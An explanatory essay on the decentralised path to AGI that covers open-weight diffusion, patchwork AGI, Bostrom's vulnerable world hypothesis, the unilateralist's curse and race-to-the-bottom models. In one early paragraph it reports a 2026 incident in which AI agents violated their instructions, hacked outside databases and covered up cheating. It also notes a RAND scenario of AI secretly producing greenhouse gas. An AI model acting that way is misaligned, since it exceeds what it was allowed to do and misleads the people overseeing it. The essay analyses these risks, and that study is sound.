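# The decentralised path to AGI and the risk that the most reckless actors decide the outcome

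## What is the decentralised path to AGI, and what is the worry about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some writers set the bar higher, at every task that humans routinely perform. The decentralised path to AGI is a future in which many independent developers or users hold AI of roughly that power at about the same time. The alternative is that one company, government or machine gets there first and stays in control. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) points out that until recently most discussion of advanced AI assumed the alternative. If a single system was going to run everything, all that mattered was whether that system was safe.

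If many actors have AGI, making one system safe is not enough. If each actor can cause mass harm, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful, least informed or least stable of them. A reckless actor here is anyone who takes a risk of mass harm that most others would refuse.

### Misuse, accidents and misaligned AI

A reckless actor can do harm on purpose or by mistake. Misuse is when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm, for instance by having a model write software that shuts down a hospital. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a model with access to a company's servers deletes the wrong ones. A misaligned AI causes harm by pursuing aims its makers didn't mean it to have.

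Real cases are not always easy to classify. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Some observers attributed this to independent intelligences, others to poor programming. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of technological alarm find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they grant that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

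For the decentralised path the distinction matters less than one might expect, because in every case somebody has to build or run the system. A careless person may release a misaligned AI, and a malicious one may give orders to an AI that obeys perfectly, which is why Seth Herd could ask, in the title of an essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he separates the misuse of AI by individuals and small organisations to cause destruction from its misuse by large, established actors to seize power, which he considers probably the greater worry. The argument about reckless actors mostly concerns individuals and small organisations, but any remedy that concentrates AI in fewer hands raises his concern about large actors seizing power.

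### Who would hold the technology

In the most familiar form of the decentralised path, a few large rival laboratories can each build AGI and none is far ahead. They have offices and investors and are subject to governments, so a regulator at least knows where to find them. A reckless actor here is a company that tests too little or launches too early.

Open-weight models greatly increase the number of people who could use AI recklessly. Their weights, the numerical parameters they acquire in training, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some of these models need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, are Chinese. A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for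 dangerous requests, improve its safeguards and close accounts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that a company loses this control when it publishes the weights.

AGI could also arrive without anyone having built it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis: general intelligence first appears in a network of specialised agents, none of which is an AGI. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and delegates the search for news and company filings to a second. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the first writes the summary. Together they produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The economic argument is that a top model costs too much for most tasks,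 so businesses buy cheaper specialists and connect them through shared communication standards. Human institutions already combine specialists in this way, and Eric Drexler proposed a similar picture of AI in 2019.

The hypothesis is an argument and not a finding, but if it is right, safety testing becomes harder, because regulators can test a single model before release while a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment when it becomes AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range, and for clusters of agents that form a stable core. Such monitoring is still mostly a proposal. The governance architecture in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) tracks single agents and pairs of agents, and has no mechanism for spotting such a core. Tomašev and colleagues also think a better orchestrator,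 the program that divides up the work, might suddenly turn a network into AGI, and one person could introduce it.

They do see an advantage in the patchwork, because rules for transactions between agents may be easier to write and enforce than rules for what happens inside a single artificial mind. But this depends on a controlled market in which every agent has a registered identity and a legal owner, and someone running a downloaded model at home has no obvious reason to join.

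### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised it about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared these technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that almost nobody could get, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups with the right knowledge could cause accidents or misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because a bomb explodes only once, while an organism or a tiny machine can copy itself.

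Joy had little faith in technical shields, which he expected to come too late and to be about as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. He saw relinquishment, a decision to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, as the only alternative, and cited the American abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The breakthrough to molecular "assemblers" that he thought quite likely within twenty years has not come. His contrast between technologies that need rare materials and technologies that need only knowledge has held up better, though AI fits it only partly, because a finished model can be copied as easily as any other file but training one takes a great many advanced chips.

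Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, carried the question over to AGI. (The phrase "vulnerable world" recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that some technologies would, by default, almost certainly devastate civilisation.) Asya Bergal asked what follows if building unsafe AGI is much easier than building safe AGI, so that a very large number of people can do the former before anyone can do the latter. She listed conditions that would make this likely:

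- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software, and not computing power, is what limits progress.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

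She also described a related case in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world from the unsafe AGI that soon follows.

Bergal presented this as an intuition from watching small teams reproduce the results of large organisations with far fewer resources, in a field where openness helped employers to recruit. She was unsure whether the scenario deserved its own category. The condition about computing power is the most open to doubt, since an individual cannot pay to train a leading model. Open weights offer a way round this, because one organisation pays for the training and publishes the result, and everybody else needs only the hardware to run it. Bergal's question is therefore partly about which organisations publish their models, and which models they publish.

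Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, turned the same thought into a deadline. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, observes that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so that ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI. He puts the interval at two years: that long after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can as well. If the strongest actors all hold back, they postpone the deadline, and only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would lift it. Nor does it help to build something weak and harmless. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, and does nothing to stop the next laboratory. He concludes that whoever first has a controllable AGI must use it to prevent all the others, by an act of roughly the magnitude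 of destroying every AI chip on Earth. (He offers the chips as an illustration of scale, not as a plan.)

The two years and the five actors are Yudkowsky's estimates, and he does not explain how he reached them. His belief that an AGI would kill everyone comes from separate arguments about how hard it is to give a machine the right aims. A reader can reject those arguments and still accept the deadline, because even obedient AGI would be dangerous if it spread to people with bad aims.

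### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writings and the more recent ones on misuse yield an argument with five premises:

1. The capability spreads from the leading developers to many other actors.
2. The capability permits mass harm.
3. One actor is enough to cause that harm.
4. Among many actors, some will be reckless.
5. Nobody can stop them in time.

If all five are true, everyone else's caution does not prevent the catastrophe. The argument fails if any one is false, though a smaller danger may remain.

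Spread is the easiest of these to measure, using the diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That estimate covers only hacking. The lag alone also doesn't show whether a model six months behind is dangerous, because that depends on what the leading models could do six months earlier.

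The spread of advanced AI depends partly on whether developers choose to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, has adopted a policy that could keep its strongest models closed, according to Inc. Russia. If a model matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it releases the weights. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, would still release open models, so one developer's restraint slows the spread only if its rivals also show restraint.

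Whether the capability permits mass harm depends on uplift, which is how much it increases someone's ability to cause harm beyond what their existing tools allow. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers, in their own reports, and risk teams at government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. This is an informed judgement but falls short of a demonstration. Real attacks and trials that compare people working with and without AI are better evidence.

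The worry also assumes that a single actor could cause mass harm. A technology can make mass harm possible and still require a large organisation or a rare ingredient, such as the enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. AI supplies knowledge and, in hacking, much of the labour, but it does not by itself supply a laboratory or the practical skill to work in one. The history of earlier dangerous technologies is relevant to this premise, especially which ones had a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments could control their spread.

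Among a very large number of people, some will almost certainly be reckless, so the risk depends on whether those people are also capable. At present they mostly are not, but Amodei's central claim about misuse is that AI will change this. It could give a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist, who is unlikely to share the loner's motives. He takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for a process lasting months, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers this weak protection, because the motive "only has to materialize once". The natural way to test these claims is to examine records of who has attempted mass killing and how.

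Recklessness also has different causes, which call for different responses. The least careful actor might be a company that cuts its safety tests short to launch before a competitor. The least informed might be a hobbyist who finds a downloaded model's safeguards a nuisance and removes them without knowing what they prevented. The least stable might be someone in a violent crisis who wants others to die with them. Liability law can deter the company and a clear warning may be enough for the hobbyist, but neither will do much to stop the person in crisis or a committed terrorist, who is careful, well informed and calm.

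The claim that nobody can stop them in time is the most disputed, because the spread of AI also helps defenders. It depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard a harm is to cause compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit. It also depends on how much warning society gets between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Amodei expects the balance to differ by field. He is pessimistic about biology because a pathogen spreads on its own, while vaccination and treatment have to be organised. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill, and he has some hope that defence can keep pace in computer security. The speed at which defenders repaired their systems when an open-weight model caught up at hacking in 2026 is direct evidence on whether it can.

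Many casual versions of the argument overlook these differences. They combine the short diffusion lag from hacking with the millions of deaths from biology and treat the two as one threat, but the argument works only if all five premises hold in the same field.

### Two meanings of "race to the bottom"

People often call all this a "race to the bottom", a phrase that covers two separate claims. One is that rivals copy the lowest standard of care because higher standards take more money or time. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this could happen among AI agents. If rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may prefer agents without them, and the safer agents would lose business. Developers face a similar pressure. Amodei says the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons make up nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models,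 and he fears that companies will remove theirs to save the money.

The other claim needs no imitation. Every developer but one may keep to the highest standards, and the exception does the damage alone.

Adding more actors can even affect the two risks in opposite ways. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In equilibrium every player chooses the same level of activity, however much each values the prize, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. This is a strong form of the imitation claim. Yet in this model the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional players reduce the recklessness. In contrast, the risk that one actor does the damage alone grows with the number of actors,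 because each new holder of a dangerous capability is one more person who might use it.

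## Why would the worst actor decide the outcome rather than the average one?

Most people who gained the power to destroy a city would not use it, so it isn't obvious why spreading that power should be so dangerous. Bostrom explores this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

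In this imagined history, Szilard could not keep the secret for long. Few physicists would stop publishing without being told why, and telling them would spread the idea. If a government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students and professors would wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them would work it out. Eventually any inventive science student could make a bomb. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would then destroy many cities, however well everyone else behaved.

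### Bostrom's conditions

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the general form of this story. If technological development continues, Bostrom suggests, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for a world order, like the present one, with three features:

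- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
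- **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

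"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per incident can qualify even if it is harder to use. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom doubts that this would qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, it would qualify, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

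One group would be enough to cause a catastrophe with the germ. With easy nukes, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, and Bostrom thinks they would. If each person has even a small chance of wanting to do this, a large enough population will contain many who do.

He contrasts these cases with a much worse version of global warming, in which a great many people each do slight damage because it is convenient or profitable. There would be no problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive did so. Ordinary people's behaviour decides the outcome in that scenario, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability depends on very unusual people.

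### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that *n* actors can each cause a catastrophe alone, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. One actor refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does not refrain is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1% a year, the yearly risk is about 1% with 10 actors, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000, even though each actor is equally dangerous in all three cases. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so 10 actors over a century also produce a risk of 63%.

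Real actors differ in how much risk they pose. Suppose that 999 of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe in a year, while the last has a 10% chance. The total risk is 10.09%. Halving the risk from all 999 careful actors would lower the total to 10.04%, while halving the risk from the reckless one alone would lower it to 5.09%.

The mean risk does matter, because when individual risks are small, the total is roughly the number of actors multiplied by the mean. In this example the mean is about 0.01%, and 1,000 identical actors at that level would produce a total risk of 9.6%, close to the true figure. But this mean is a hundred times the risk from a typical actor, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Somebody who interviewed fifty of the thousand would probably miss that person and conclude that the group was safe.

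Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the same formula into a model of how long a civilisation survives. (His larger subject was why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy.) John Sotos, a physician, writes *E* for the number of entities that control a means of ending civilisation and *P* for the yearly probability that any one of them uses it. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is about

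0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival of at least 1,000 years then requires each leader's yearly probability to stay below 0.035%. Biotechnology could make *E* far larger. To gauge how large, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more publications. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but uses the authors as a proxy for those who could exploit a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one.

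If *E* rose to only 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years. With a million such people and *P* at one in a billion, which Sotos considers optimistic, the median survival time is 700 years. If the number of actors, *E*, grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

*P* covers every reason for triggering the catastrophe, including hatred, mental illness, gullibility and ineptitude, so it applies to accidents as well as misuse. *E* already accounts for defence, because someone whose attack would fail does not control a means of ending civilisation. Sotos argues that defence may not soon bring *E* back to zero, because each new kind of attack may need its own remedy. People must also detect the attack, then develop, make and distribute the remedy before the disease takes hold.

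### Which harms have a weakest link

This arithmetic assumes that one failure is enough. Economists have studied when that is true. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) is about public goods, such as flood protection, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). He illustrates the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so an inhabitant who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing.

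Hal Varian, another economist, applied this to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, published as a book chapter in 2004. He illustrates the cases with city walls. If the strength of a single wall comes from the combined work of all its builders, security depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

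Varian then asks how much effort people would choose to make if each weighed the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. In the weakest-link case, nobody wants to do more than the person doing least, so the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the level of effort. In the total-effort case, the person with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. When costs differ between people, a larger group tends to have a lower minimum and a higher maximum ratio of benefit to cost, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow and total-effort systems become more reliable.

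This result depends on people having different costs and benefits. If these are the same for everyone, Varian finds that adding people does not make a weakest-link system less reliable. In the earlier formula, each additional actor raises the risk even if all are equally careful, because each brings another independent chance of failure. Varian's model fits failures caused by a lasting lack of care, such as a company never paying for proper testing, while the formula fits chance failures that could happen to anybody.

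Whether a harm has a weakest link depends mainly on how far the damage from one incident can reach. The clearest example is an engineered germ that spreads from person to person, because a single release can do all the damage and can't be undone. Online fraud is closer to a total-effort problem. Each swindler takes a little and the losses add up, so a modest improvement in most people's habits helps more than stopping any one criminal. Protection is a best-shot problem when one success can serve everybody. For example, a single laboratory can develop a vaccine, and a single programmer can fix software that millions of people use.

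Varian notes that many systems mix these cases, and so do many threats. Preventing the release of a germ is a weakest-link problem, designing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, and slowing the spread by staying at home is a total-effort problem. Defending an organisation against hackers is usually a weakest-link problem, since an intruder needs only one way in. Defending a whole country looks more like a total-effort problem, because breaking into one hospital does not open the others unless they all run the same faulty software.

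Some experimental evidence is encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules with volunteers and found, as theory predicts, that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. A person who slacks under the weakest-link rule suffers for it directly, since no one else can make up the difference. This should help with careless laboratories, provided they understand the danger, because they would be among the victims of a catastrophe they caused.

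It does nothing about somebody who wants the wall to fall. Varian models such an attacker separately, as someone whose effort subtracts from the defender's. If the attacker's costs are high relative to what he stands to gain, he gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If they are low, the defender has to make every effort and the attack continues anyway. Members of the apocalyptic residual care about success more than almost anything else, so raising their costs a little would be unlikely to discourage them.

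### Well-meaning actors who get it wrong

An actor can also be the dangerous exception without being malicious or even careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates its value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

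Suppose that the step is in fact harmful, with a true value of −1, and that each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead follows from the same formula as before, with 16% in place of *p*:

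| Actors able to go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and nobody is biased towards action, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But the low estimates have no effect, because a person who decides against the step cannot stop others from taking it. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which the average judgement of a large group tends to be close to the truth if its members are individually more often right than wrong. In this model, the highest estimate decides the outcome, and it gets further from the truth as the group grows.

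Bostrom and colleagues named the problem the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has often overpaid. Armstrong (2016) remarks in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced them. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

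A more recent example is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to be extinct in nature. In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans published an account of how it had built the virus, which it hoped would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. Critics answered that vaccines already existed and that the publication would make it easier for somebody to recreate smallpox. Other laboratories capable of this work had not done it, but once one team had published, their restraint no longer protected anyone. This has the structure of the unilateralist's curse, though it doesn't show that the team was wrong. The other laboratories may have had no interest in horsepox, and experts disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

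Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. Of the several ways they discuss to do this, the most obvious is to share information and talk, but this can be slow, may not produce agreement, and is self-defeating if the information is itself the danger.

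An actor who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If their decision makes the difference, they are the most optimistic of the group and have therefore probably overestimated the value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values vary around zero with the same spread as the errors in the actors' estimates, each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54 before going ahead, and each of four at least 1. With four actors, this would cut the chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, while a step worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

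The last remedy is to let somebody else decide. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a rule under which the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because only one person's estimate would count. The best precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

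These remedies suit a small number of AI developers who know of one another and are each deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They work less well across borders, because if every developer obeys its own country's law, the decision passes to the country most in favour of publication. The curse then reappears among governments. The remedies also do not restrain anyone who does not care about the common good.

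Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history poses a problem for their principle, because much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission to argue that acting alone deserves more credit than the theory gives it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies were often too deferential to authority, so a bias towards action may have corrected for that deference. The record of mavericks is also less reassuring when a mistake would be irreversible. A society can recover from many bad leaks and inventions, so it can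 tolerate them for the sake of the good ones, but it may not recover from even one engineered pandemic.

### Independence, fixed risks and the lone actor

The calculations so far assume that actors fail independently, that each actor's risk stays the same, and that one failure is enough to decide the outcome, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Actors who resemble one another provide fewer independent chances of failure. If 1,000 companies run the same AI model and the only danger is a hidden fault that would affect all of them at once, the yearly risk stays at 0.1% instead of rising to 63%. Similarly, ten laboratories whose staff read the same research will make similar mistakes about whether to publish, so the figure of 82% is too high for them. Dependence can also increase the risk. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would put the idea in everyone's mind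 and lead more people to consider it.

Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect to dependence. Sotos remarks that if *P* varied around the same mean, survival times would be even shorter than in his model. This is right if the actors differ from one another, but wrong if they all share one unknown value. Suppose the true risk per actor is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The mean is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 actors causes a catastrophe within a year is 43% rather than 63%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them poses any risk.

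Each actor's risk can also change. A near miss might make everybody more careful, but Sotos leaves near misses out. The risk also depends on how people acquire the capability. David Manheim, a specialist in catastrophic risk, notes in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. According to the same article, those who do rarely have deep biological expertise, which is the gap that Amodei fears AI will close. If AI replaces years of training, it increases the number of capable people and may also increase the average risk each of them poses, because the training no longer acts as a filter. The two increases multiply. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who acquires the skill solely to end civilisation. That person's *P* is 1, and the median survival time drops to zero.

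The assumption that one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe makes the most difference. Suppose that 1,000 actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, and that civilisation can absorb nine incidents in a year but not ten. The chance of at least one incident is 63%, but the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. This protection disappears quickly if recklessness becomes more common. If each actor's yearly risk is 1%, there are ten incidents in an average year, and the chance of ten or more is above one half. The outcome then depends on the size of the reckless minority rather than on any single person. The claim that the worst actor decides the outcome is therefore strongest for contagious germs and much weaker for attacks that harm one target at a time.

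### Objections to the evidence

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 response to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people claim small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, but that he has never seen a data series showing this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who maintained in 2012 that one person alone can kill no more people than a person could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg found that weapons became steeply deadlier up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally deadly per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

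Hanson also worries that planning around extreme and unlikely scenarios may lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, especially since stronger governance has extreme and unlikely dangers of its own.

The lack of an upward trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been rising steadily for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might replace the large support teams that Sandberg describes, and both he and Kelly wrote before capable language models existed. Bostrom's claim also concerns a technology that nobody has discovered yet, and a single discovery could end a flat trend.

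In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, but once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that consumed everything in its path. Before such a fire, the planet's records would show no trend either. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry.

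But Nielsen also doubts that anybody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Even a catastrophe would not prove that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. He also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building regulations, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it. No technology is therefore a Type-1 vulnerability by its nature alone. The values of *n* and *p* describe a society at a particular time, and the society can change them.

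An article in Breakthrough Journal urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe, as well as the path by which it would happen. Its example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study. According to the article, the study ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The article asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads.

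Sotos's model is open to the same kind of criticism, because nobody has measured either of its inputs. If each of 180,000 capable people poses a yearly risk of one in ten million, the median survival time is about 39 years. If the risk is one in a billion, it is about 3,900 years, and if it is one in 100,000, it is less than five months. The PubMed search does not help to choose between these risk estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally that such figures, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated method.

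The objection rules out any claim to know how long civilisation has left, but it matters less for comparisons between cases. As long as the total risk stays small, ten times as many independent actors bring nearly ten times the risk, and where one actor accounts for most of the danger, making the others more careful will barely help. These conclusions otherwise require only that the assumptions about independence and a lone actor roughly hold, which people can investigate for a particular harm without an exact value of *p*.

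It may also be possible to estimate *p* from smaller events. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford, an economist, likes this approach because smaller losses do occur, so people can count them and might learn something from them about larger ones. That seems reasonable for accidents, where the same carelessness can have small or large consequences. It is less reliable for deliberate harm, because most of the criminals behind the smaller losses want money and would have no use for a catastrophe.

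## Does competition pull careful developers down to the level of reckless ones?

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Several researchers have formally modelled how strong this pressure is, and AI companies made decisions in 2026 that can be compared with the models.

### When only the winner's safety counts

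The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

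A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all *n* teams choose the same *s*, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

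*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams take more care. More teams mean less care, because each is less likely to win and therefore gives less weight to the disaster it would cause by winning.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It therefore takes no precautions when a rival is exactly level with it, even though it would take every precaution if it had no rivals.

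With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More hostility increases the risk, and teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. More teams also increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still think the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to merge them.

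### When any competitor can cause the disaster

In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a version of the technology, so nobody has to finish first. Loosening the restrictions on a player's version makes it more competitive, but everybody dies if the loosest player reaches an unknown threshold.

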